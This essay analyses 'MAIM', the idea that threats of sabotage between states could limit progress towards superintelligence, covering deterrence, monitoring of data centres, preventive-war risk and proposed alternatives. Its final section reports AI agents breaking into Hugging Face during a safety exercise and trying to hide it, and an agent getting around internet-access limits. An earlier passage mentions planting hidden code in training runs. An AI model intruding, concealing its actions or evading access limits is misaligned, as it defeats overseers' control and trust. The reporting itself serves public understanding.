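Developers watch a model's performance closely during its main training run. Abecassis argues that if a saboteur corrupts the run, the developers will probably notice, go back to the last sound copy and continue. A cyberweapon designed to wreck the chips themselves would have to work on several kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and staff could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached only a fraction of its possible targets. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers are increasingly able to train a model across several locations.

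If all this is right, the threat may fail even against a cautious government. Within days of the proposal's publication, Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses its AI project whether it halts the project itself or continues and is sabotaged. The loss is essentially the same either way, so the threat gives the state little reason to halt.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government values success at 100 and must spend 10 to attempt it. If sabotage would ruin the attempt four times out of five, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, compared with 0 for halting. Sabotage would have to succeed more than nine times in ten to make halting the better choice. Now suppose that successful sabotage also does 30 worth of damage to something else the government cares about. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −14, so the government should halt. This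 is why Abecassis thinks a state that relied on MAIM would end up threatening much more than the AI project. It would move from denial to punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND argument and answer it with their point that threats can slow a project even when they fail to deter it. They also doubt that any government would race regardless of the consequences once it foresaw the whole series of responses.

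If sabotage only slows a project, it does not limit how far the project can go, and the state that owns the project has not been held back in the sense that the argument for a standoff requires. Repeated setbacks would still postpone superintelligence to some extent, which may be enough for a reader who cares only about gaining time.

There are better answers to the claim about costs. It is most convincing for the mildest kinds of sabotage, because a government that halts voluntarily can keep its data centres running for ordinary customers, but one that loses them to missiles loses that income too. In the later analysis, Delaney also suggests a form of sabotage that starting again might not fix. China could plant hidden code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to put its own models to military use, which it would need to do to turn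 a lead in AI into dominance.

### Deterring the saboteur

A state that threatens sabotage can be threatened in return. Wildeford and Delaney point to the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might therefore risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and a missile attack on a data centre would be more dangerous still. Beijing could decide to accept the possibility of American domination instead. Washington could encourage that decision by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and concealing its projects' progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage regime without agreed red lines.

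Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be self-defence and that governments will come to see it that way. This might make other countries more forgiving, but it would matter less to the state whose data centre was sabotaged. They also cite the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation to show that an imprecise red line can deter. But if that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter sabotage of data centres, which are becoming just as important to the economy.

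However, threats to retaliate also have a credibility problem. Few people would believe that an American president would start a nuclear war because a foreign agency had spoiled a training run, particularly if nobody could prove which agency did it. Covert, limited sabotage is therefore hard to deter, much harder than large, open attacks. The two objections are stronger together, because the attacks a state would dare to carry out would mostly cause delay, and it would be most afraid to launch the ones that could end a project.

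### What an outsider can see

Some parts of an AI project are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as updated on 6 November, ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824. The researchers use satellite images, building permits and company statements. They calculate a site's power from the type and number of its chips if they know them, and otherwise estimate it from the cooling equipment. That equipment is what makes large sites so easy to find, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

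About four out of five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. New Carlisle could plausibly be between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The same methods work on Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of capacity and the computing power of some 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The change log, *AI data centers updates* (2026), shows that Epoch had just lowered these figures from 184 megawatts and 89,000 chips. A private institute can therefore measure a foreign site well enough to notice a big project, and governments with better satellites and spies can presumably do more.

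The ranking covers each site's capacity, not the work done there. A data centre may run below full power, and its operator can divide it among many tasks. Epoch AI also warns that the ranking misses smaller sites, which could matter if developers learned to train models across several of them.

The most important change inside an AI company during 2026 was almost invisible from outside. In September Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.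 Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August AI was collaborating or leading in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

A foreign intelligence service that watched Anthropic over those six months could have followed the construction at New Carlisle and tested each model the company released, but it would have learned little about the index from either. Satellite images would not have shown the AI agents on the company's main internal platform, where about 30,000 were working at any one time in August. Anthropic had acknowledged in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks cannot reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

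Hackers might have found that evidence. Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, and an intelligence service that had stolen the same records could have made a similar estimate. After 17 September it could have read the figure in the newspapers. Anthropic plans to publish such measurements regularly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. Rivals would learn more from these steps than from satellites, but the steps are voluntary, and a company that expected sabotage would have good reason to stop publishing.

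Experts can disagree widely even when they have good data. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess that AI had sped up the work of Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times, far below the fourfold gain in the title. Its author studies these questions for a living and has discussed them with people at the company. A foreign analyst with a stolen archive would face the same disagreement, and would have to resolve it well enough to advise a government on whether to attack. If that government's red line were fully autonomous research, the index would have given it no grounds to act, since none of the work had reached AL5.

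States have had trouble judging a rival's progress even with excellent physical evidence. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Superintelligence is unlikely to leave similar physical traces, and governments may recognise it only gradually.

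Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, mainly criticises the idea in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) on the grounds that states would struggle to track their rivals' progress. He argues that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable guides because new algorithms or more efficient learning from data can matter just as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold also thinks that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that a state would have to watch many laboratories at once, some with several sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who finds out how far a rival has got may steal its methods.

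Arnold expects China to see more of American AI work than the United States sees of China's. American companies have been careless about security, and an open society is easier to spy on than an authoritarian one. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some insight, but he thinks their laboratories are much harder to infiltrate. This would weaken a mutual limit on AI progress, because the United States would have less reason to stop if it knew China could watch it and suspected that it could not watch back.

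Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make foreign laboratories easier to observe. But their answer does less to show that the threats would limit AI progress, because a threat to stop a rival at a certain point depends on knowing when the rival has reached it.

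### Whether China would notice and act in time

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote the article on nuclear deterrence with Wildeford. He later tried to put numbers on the disagreement in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that the United States leads and that China does the sabotage. It reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

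Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He thinks China will watch American AI closely and that its spies will often succeed. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Those who doubt it might concentrate on other designs and find out too late that they were wrong. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than tracking its progress, and even a very capable AI would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal before anyone responded.

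The threat of sabotage matters only if AI systems take months or years to improve themselves, which Delaney considers likely. If they improved very quickly, China might not notice until it was too late. If they improved very slowly, China could keep up, and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage.

Delaney's second claim, which he gives a probability of about 60%, is that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. China could not rely on American promises, because a country with a decisive advantage would face no outside pressure to keep them. As a partial remedy, Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would accept this limit. Several things could hold China back, including fear of escalation and the lack of a clear line. China might also believe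 that it could stay close behind by stealing American models. Wildeford and Delaney's earlier joint article also noted that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A defender of MAIM replied beneath that article that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Such a world might be fairly stable, but AI progress would have no ceiling, since both sides would keep improving the stolen and original models.

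The third claim, also put at about 60%, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might agree to slow its own development in return. But politicians who favour confrontation could portray a settlement as weakness. Americans might also think China was bluffing, since it has repeatedly issued "final warnings" that came to little.

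Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney takes as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. The result is sensitive to modest changes in the figures. It would be just over half if each were 80%, and one in eight if each were 50%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they are useful for showing where critics and supporters disagree.

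Delaney's definitions also suggest that his 25% total understates the chance of a delay. His second claim already requires attacks that set American AI back by six months, and the first two claims together come to 42%. The drop to 25% reflects the chance that Washington would not then give up the race. The calculation also leaves out the case in which the threat works without China having to carry it out. Delaney recognises this possibility, noting that if American leaders expected sabotage and expected to give way, they might do best not to race, or at least not visibly.

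A six-month delay is much less than a ceiling on AI progress. Delaney treats whether the arrangement would last for years as a separate question, and thinks that depends on whether each side could verify that the other was complying. If they could not, both would feel pressure to break out first.

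## The case that the standoff ends in an attack

Threats of sabotage could limit AI progress for a while and then end in an attack. Barnett and Scher think such threats could slow AI development, but they rate the risk of war in that situation as high. On this view, the limit lasts only while each state believes it could still disable the other's project later. A government that fears it is about to lose that ability has a reason to attack at once, so a limit that had held for years could end within days.

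### Why rivals could not trust a promise of restraint

The political scientist James Fearon described the underlying problem in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so he asked why sensible governments do not always settle. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 a year to lasting damage from the fighting. Each can then expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 a year from war, but would get 50 from an equal split.

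One of Fearon's explanations for war is that governments hide their strength and resolve, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when power is shifting. If one of two states will be strong enough next year to win nine wars out of ten, its rival will then expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting and will have to accept almost any terms. The rising state may sincerely offer to keep the equal split for ever, but no court or police force can hold it to the offer. The rival can fight now and expect 40 a year, or take 50 this year and very little afterwards. Unless it cares only about the present, it fights to avoid the settlement it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

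The shift in power has to be large and fast to give the rival a reason to attack. If the rising state gained only a percentage point a year, waiting a year would hurt its rival much less than fighting would, and the rival could choose to wait again the next year.

Superintelligence might cause a very large and fast shift in the balance of power. *Against racing to AGI* includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and treats it as especially plausible when a state's adversaries cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate it. Threats of sabotage take the place of that commitment. Each government tolerates the other's data centres because it thinks it could disable them if it had to, but neither can promise to leave the other with that ability.

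Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AGI might help countries make binding commitments and monitor arms agreements, which would address the cause Fearon described. But that help would come from the kind of system the states are trying to stop one another from building.

### When preventive attack is most likely

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied how strongly AGI would create this kind of pressure. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would follow politically if progress towards AGI continued. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). In that version, the pressure to attack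 depends on four variables:

- the nature of the expected shift in power, including its size, its speed and how long it would last
- how well the available kinds of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, where "conflict" includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds AGI first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind may then feel it has time to catch up, as Clark explains. Before attacking, even a very frightened government would have to believe that it could use force without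 starting a general war that would ruin it anyway.

The researchers considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. This fits poorly with MAIM, in which the typical saboteur is a state that has fallen behind. A state that already had AGI might find an attack easier because it would have better weapons and would know that the technology worked. Under a ceiling on AI progress, no state would have a monopoly, but a leader close to one might reason similarly about the state behind it.

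Some American analysts have begun to consider such an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might try to halt a Chinese AGI project. It also raises the option of military strikes on Chinese data centres. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents listed the report as *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although the report's summary recommends only the exercise. The report also gives reasons for calm, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find cost-effective uses for it, and that AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community.

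MAIM's supporters expect a limit on AI progress to form once governments understand how much is at stake, but according to the study by Burdette and Demelash, that same understanding makes an attack more likely. Clark sees a similar problem for anyone who advises governments on AI. Explaining to leaders how powerful AI could become may be honest, but it may also make them more willing to use force.

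### How a small change in belief could lead to an attack

An invented example shows how sharply the decision can turn. Imagine that a state holds half of everything that it and its rival compete for. If the rival's AI project succeeds, the state expects to keep only 5%, so it stands to lose 45%. It puts the probability that the project will succeed at *q*. An attack would stop the project with probability *r* and would cost *c*, measured as a share of everything at stake. An attack pays when

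0.45 × *q* × *r* > *c*.

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.27 × *q*, so an attack is worthwhile once *q* is above 0.1 / 0.27, or about 37%. An attack would prevent an average loss of 0.0945 at 35%, slightly less than *c*, and 0.108 at 40%, slightly more. One defector's report could easily move an estimate of *q* by five percentage points. Governments don't decide by formula, but fear could still grow for years without visibly affecting policy until a small increase led to an attack.

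A stable ceiling keeps *q* low. The rival holds back because it knows going further would push the other side's estimate above the threshold, and the other side sees the restraint and stays calm. The arrangement can work without trust, but only if both governments have roughly the same idea of where the threshold is.

The threshold depends heavily on how likely the state thinks a wider war is. Half of the cost in the example might be lost trade and diplomatic damage, and the other half a 10% chance of a war that would destroy the 50% the state now holds. If the state thought the chance of war was 20%, *c* would rise to 0.15 and the threshold to about 56%. If it thought the chance of war was 45%, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the rival was certain to succeed. The example also assumes that a successful attack stops the project for good. If the rival could rebuild within a year,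 the attack would be worth much less.

### How much the losing state would really lose

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power far enough to justify an attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will probably not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm one of them, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and because nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, he doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A state that feared a perfect missile defence could also smuggle nuclear weapons into the enemy's country in advance. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a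 tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has gained no noticeable power to coerce it despite being vastly stronger.

If Fearon is right, the losing state in the example would keep much more than 5%. If it kept 30%, the threshold for an attack would rise from 37% to 83%. If it kept a third or more, an attack would never be worthwhile.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fears were unjustified. Fearon also thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

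His argument is uncomfortable for both sides of this debate. If leaders accepted it, they would have little reason to attack a rival's project or to threaten an attack. The danger of war would disappear, but so would the limit on AI progress, and companies would continue towards superintelligence.

### What could push a state across the threshold

In the simple example, the state must decide immediately, but a real government can often wait and learn more. Suppose the state puts *q* at 40%, and that in a year it will know for certain whether the rival's project is going to succeed. If an attack would still work as well then, the state can wait and strike only if the danger turns out to be real. Waiting is worth 0.4 × (0.27 − 0.1) = 0.068 on average, whereas attacking now is worth 0.4 × 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.008. With these numbers, the state should wait at any *q* below 100%.

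Now the rival starts to move its project into a bunker, and in a year an attack would succeed only one time in five. An attack then would prevent a loss of at most 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, less than the 0.1 the state would lose by making it, so waiting is now worth nothing. An immediate attack is still worth 0.008, so the state attacks, even though it has learned nothing new about the project itself. Hardening is therefore most likely to provoke an attack while it is under way, and *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building underground could take six to ten years.

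Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to harden their data centres, while Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant ones, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites and an attack achieves less. Completed protection would have that effect, but a rival might attack before it is finished. Dispersing data centres looks safer than building them underground, because a company can add sites one at a time and no single date marks the rival's last chance to attack. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects most measures that protect an AI industry to alarm rivals less than conventional weapons do, since they add little offensive power. That is much more reassuring to a rival that fears invasion than to one that relies on its ability to sabotage the project.

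Poor intelligence about a rival's progress could make an attack either less or more likely. RAND's Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that such intelligence would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *towards mutually assured cooperation*, argues that the same uncertainty is a reason to expect early attacks, because governments will probably recognise a decisive capability only in hindsight.

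In the example, the project's true chance of success might be either 10% or 60%. A state that considered the two equally likely would put *q* at 35% and hold back, even if the true chance were 60%. A state that put the odds at three to two in favour of 60% would put *q* at 40% and attack, even if the true chance were 10%. Better intelligence would prevent the needless attack in the second case, but it could lead to an attack in the first.

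Uncertainty about military strength adds to the problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is the kind of misjudgement Fearon describes in his other explanation for war.

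A sudden advance would raise *q* and leave less time to wait for better information. A long stall might make such advances larger. While states held back from the most dangerous projects, companies could go on buying chips and finding better methods. This would create an overhang, meaning unused capacity that allows a sudden jump once the limit is lifted. A project that broke through the ceiling after five years could move much faster than one that did so at the start, and a rival that knew this would have to react to weaker signs. AI could also speed up warfare itself and leave leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states losing ground might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. However, the CNAS report allows that AGI might emerge without a distinct moment of arrival, in which case no single event would raise the alarm.

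A state without a major AI programme has less to lose by attacking someone else's. The United States and China each have to weigh the damage to their own projects before sabotaging the other's, but Russia has much less AI industry for a victim to destroy in return. In a footnote to his chapter, Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who might happily give up a rook to take the other side's queen. If having less to lose lowered *c* in the example from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold would fall from 37% to about 19%. Restraint by the United States and China would therefore not be enough to prevent an attack if a more frightened government had the means to carry one out. Covert sabotage by such a government could also lead the victim to blame the wrong rival.

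Not every state that falls behind would want to attack. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy what it needed and put the technology to better use. Sabotage would get in the way of that plan. But he also thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat might feel the kind of strategic desperation that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941.

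### If only missiles are left

The escalation ladder depends on milder forms of sabotage continuing to work. But companies are trying to keep out hackers, and better AI may help them find weaknesses in their own systems. If they succeed, a government that still wants to stop a project will be left with physical attack.

Better security has a mixed effect on the risk of war. Suppose covert cyber sabotage has only a 20% chance of stopping the project in the example, but a cost of 0.01 because it carries little risk of retaliation. It is worthwhile once *q* is above 11%, and a missile strike, with its 60% chance of success and cost of 0.1, becomes the better choice only when *q* is above 50%. If better security made the cyberattack useless, the state would no longer attack when *q* was between 11% and 37%, but it would use missiles instead of cyber sabotage when *q* was between 37% and 50%.

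The rival would also get less warning, because without the milder acts the first unmistakable sign of an objection might be an explosion at a data centre.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives a reason to doubt that missile strikes would follow. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the example, a missile strike would never be worthwhile if its chance of success were below about 22%. If Mazarr is right, good cyber defences would remove the last usable threat and the standoff would become an open race. That would be less violent than an attack but no better for gaining time. His objection is weaker if the most advanced training still depends on a few enormous data centres, because an attacker could then concentrate on those.

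### Whether the danger comes from the race or from the threats

MAIM's defenders can reply that the race itself creates these dangers. A government that feared permanent defeat would consider attacking its rival's data centres even if nobody had published a theory of deterrence. None of the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's study depends on whether a state has announced its intentions. Rendall and colleagues likewise attribute the uncertainty and the fear of shifting power to the race.

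The reply is largely right about why states would want to attack, so a fair test of MAIM compares a race in which states threaten each other openly with one in which they have the same fears but say nothing. Open threats would reduce some of the dangers. A leader who knew that full automation of AI research would provoke an attack might not begin it, which would keep the rival's estimate of *q* low. An agreement not to build bunkers would let a worried government wait for better information, and so would inspections if the threats helped to secure them. Discussing the escalation ladder beforehand would also prevent some misunderstandings.

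But a state has to prepare attacks to make its threats credible, and the preparation makes attacking more attractive. If preparation raised the chance of success in the example from 60% to 80%, the threshold would fall from 37% to 28%. The rival would see the preparations and have a stronger motive to harden or hide its project. Leaders might also feel obliged to carry out a public threat. In his chapter, Mueller says one way to make a threat credible is to make rhetorical commitments that are politically damaging to abandon. Fear of that damage also makes it harder to ignore a violation.

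If governments came to accept sabotage of AI projects as self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, every state would face less diplomatic backlash for an attack, including states with no AI projects of their own and little interest in a stable limit on AI progress.

Open threats would do little about a sudden advance that nobody had predicted, or about the rising state's inability to make a credible promise of restraint. A clear threat may deter a rival that has not yet started a dangerous project. But once the project is under way or the rival has begun to build a bunker, the threat makes it harder for the state that issued it to hold back from attacking.

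## The case for gaining the time without threats

Open threats of sabotage can make a frightened government more willing to attack once a rival's project is under way. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the peace, or to slow AI down, that depend less on threats. The RAND analysts among them mostly want to prevent a war over AI and would not slow AI down, while researchers at MIRI want to stop the most advanced development.

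### Keeping the peace without slowing down

Michael Mazarr sets out his alternative to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM prepares for an unlikely event, a sudden leap that gives one state control over the rest. He expects thousands of small advances instead, which would reach some fields long before others. Even a very intelligent system would have to wait for experiments to confirm its discoveries and for factories to make its products, so rivals would have time to adjust. He worries more about separate incidents, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to invent a pathogen or an AI system that causes harm unprompted. Neither superpower could prevent these by attacking the other's data centres.

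Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch foreign programmes as closely as it could, and keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to become desperate. Above all, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare society to keep working through disruption. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

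Two of Mazarr's measures conflict. If both countries conceal their data centres, each will find it harder to watch the other, which may undo some of the reassurance. Mazarr can answer that gradual progress leaves little reason to panic, but that depends on leaders sharing his view. He reports that Chinese experts mostly did, and concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, an Epoch Times story (Frudd, 2026), reports that Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. A president who believes this, or a rival who thinks he does, will not be much reassured by talk of gradual change.

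Mazarr's strategy would not slow AI, since continued investment is one of its four parts. He lists alignment among the things a resilient society should work on, but researchers would have to do that work while AI advanced at its present pace.

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also of RAND, propose a strategy that they say is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to restrict the pace of progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) starts from the danger of an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. One purpose of their strategy is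 to avoid interrupting American development, whereas a sabotage standoff would interrupt it.

Both strategies could still make the race somewhat less urgent. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to skimp on safety to come first. But governments may not respond this way, and neither strategy includes a level of capability at which anyone should stop.

### Promising not to dominate

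In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the commitment problem that Fearon described. They imagine that the United States obtains AI powerful enough to "trample" other countries, meaning to end their independence, and ask how it could convince rivals beforehand that it would not do so. They discuss restraint in using such AI but not in building it.

They see two main obstacles to making such a promise believable. First, a penalty that looks severe today could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could keep its promise until it was dominant and then break it. Second, intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

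A bare assurance can prove little, as a recent remark shows. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He was talking about relations in general, not AI, and also said that Washington insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The statement was easy for him to make, and a later official could easily drop it.

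Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would penalize a broken promise or make trampling difficult or impossible. They discuss diplomacy, changes to war powers, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They think rivals would still find a promise hard to believe if they were certain that the United States was about to become dominant. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which rivals doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use dominance to destroy them.

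Partial reassurance could matter a good deal. In the earlier invented example, a state attacked once it thought its rival's project had more than about a 37% chance of success. If the state also thought there was a 50% chance that a victorious rival would take nothing from it, its expected loss would halve and the threshold would double to about 74%.

Reassurance could slow AI progress or speed it up. Patell and Guest note that frightened governments may develop AI recklessly to keep up, so reassurance might slow the countries that are behind. But it would not slow the leader, and it would weaken other states' motive to interfere with the leader's project.

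### Red lines at the chip factory

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis proposes keeping the threat but triggering it earlier, to prevent the development of advanced AI rather than to deter states while they are developing it. States would object to the production of advanced chips, or to the concentration of computing power in large data centres, long before anyone had a dangerous model.

Such a line would remove much of the uncertainty that weakens MAIM. A chip factory takes years to build, cannot move and depends on a few specialised suppliers. A government can also count chips without guessing what a model might be able to do. An attack would achieve more, because an owner can restart a training run from a saved copy but cannot quickly replace a factory. Abecassis accepts that the line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

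Of the proposals that keep a threat, this one would slow AI most directly, but it has become harder to apply. By late 2026, Amazon's site in Indiana and several others already had more computing power than a strict line could allow. Their owners would have to dismantle equipment they were using, and making people give something up is usually harder than deterring them from acquiring it. Drawing the line at chip production would avoid that problem, but existing chips would stay in use, and developers could keep finding ways to get more out of them.

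Abecassis asks why states have not already threatened or sabotaged one another to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. American controls apply pressure where he recommends it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department added restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. But these controls restrain only one side. They do not limit how far American companies can go, and they may lengthen the American lead.

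### An agreed halt

Abecassis and three MIRI colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts AI development before AI can automate AI research. The halt would last until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment, even if that takes decades. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

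The central rule limits the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). The coalition would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would rule out training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek's R1 model, which used about four times the limit. Because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models within the limit, the coalition would also restrict some research, drawing on its members' experience with nuclear and chemical weapons.

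To check compliance, governments would find existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025.

Rough arithmetic shows the reason for this limit. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so one hidden cluster would pose little danger. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of some 81,000 H100s, could switch from answering users' questions to forbidden training and reach 10²⁴ in about three and a half hours. The MIRI researchers therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant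 devices on the chips might reduce the need for visits.

A council led by the two powers would run the agreement, and each could also verify the other's compliance independently. Countries that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The researchers mention economic sanctions for those that refused, and expect the coalition to be strong enough to "sufficiently suppress" any remaining projects. They do not say there that this would mean force, but Abecassis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

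The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Only a halt that covered every country could last as long as they think alignment needs. It would also have the greatest drawbacks. They acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would create some risk of authoritarian control. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

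### What companies did in 2026

Some companies did slow down in 2026, without a treaty and for reasons of their own. In July nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the incident as an example of what the US and Chinese governments now worry about. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI promised a wider pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

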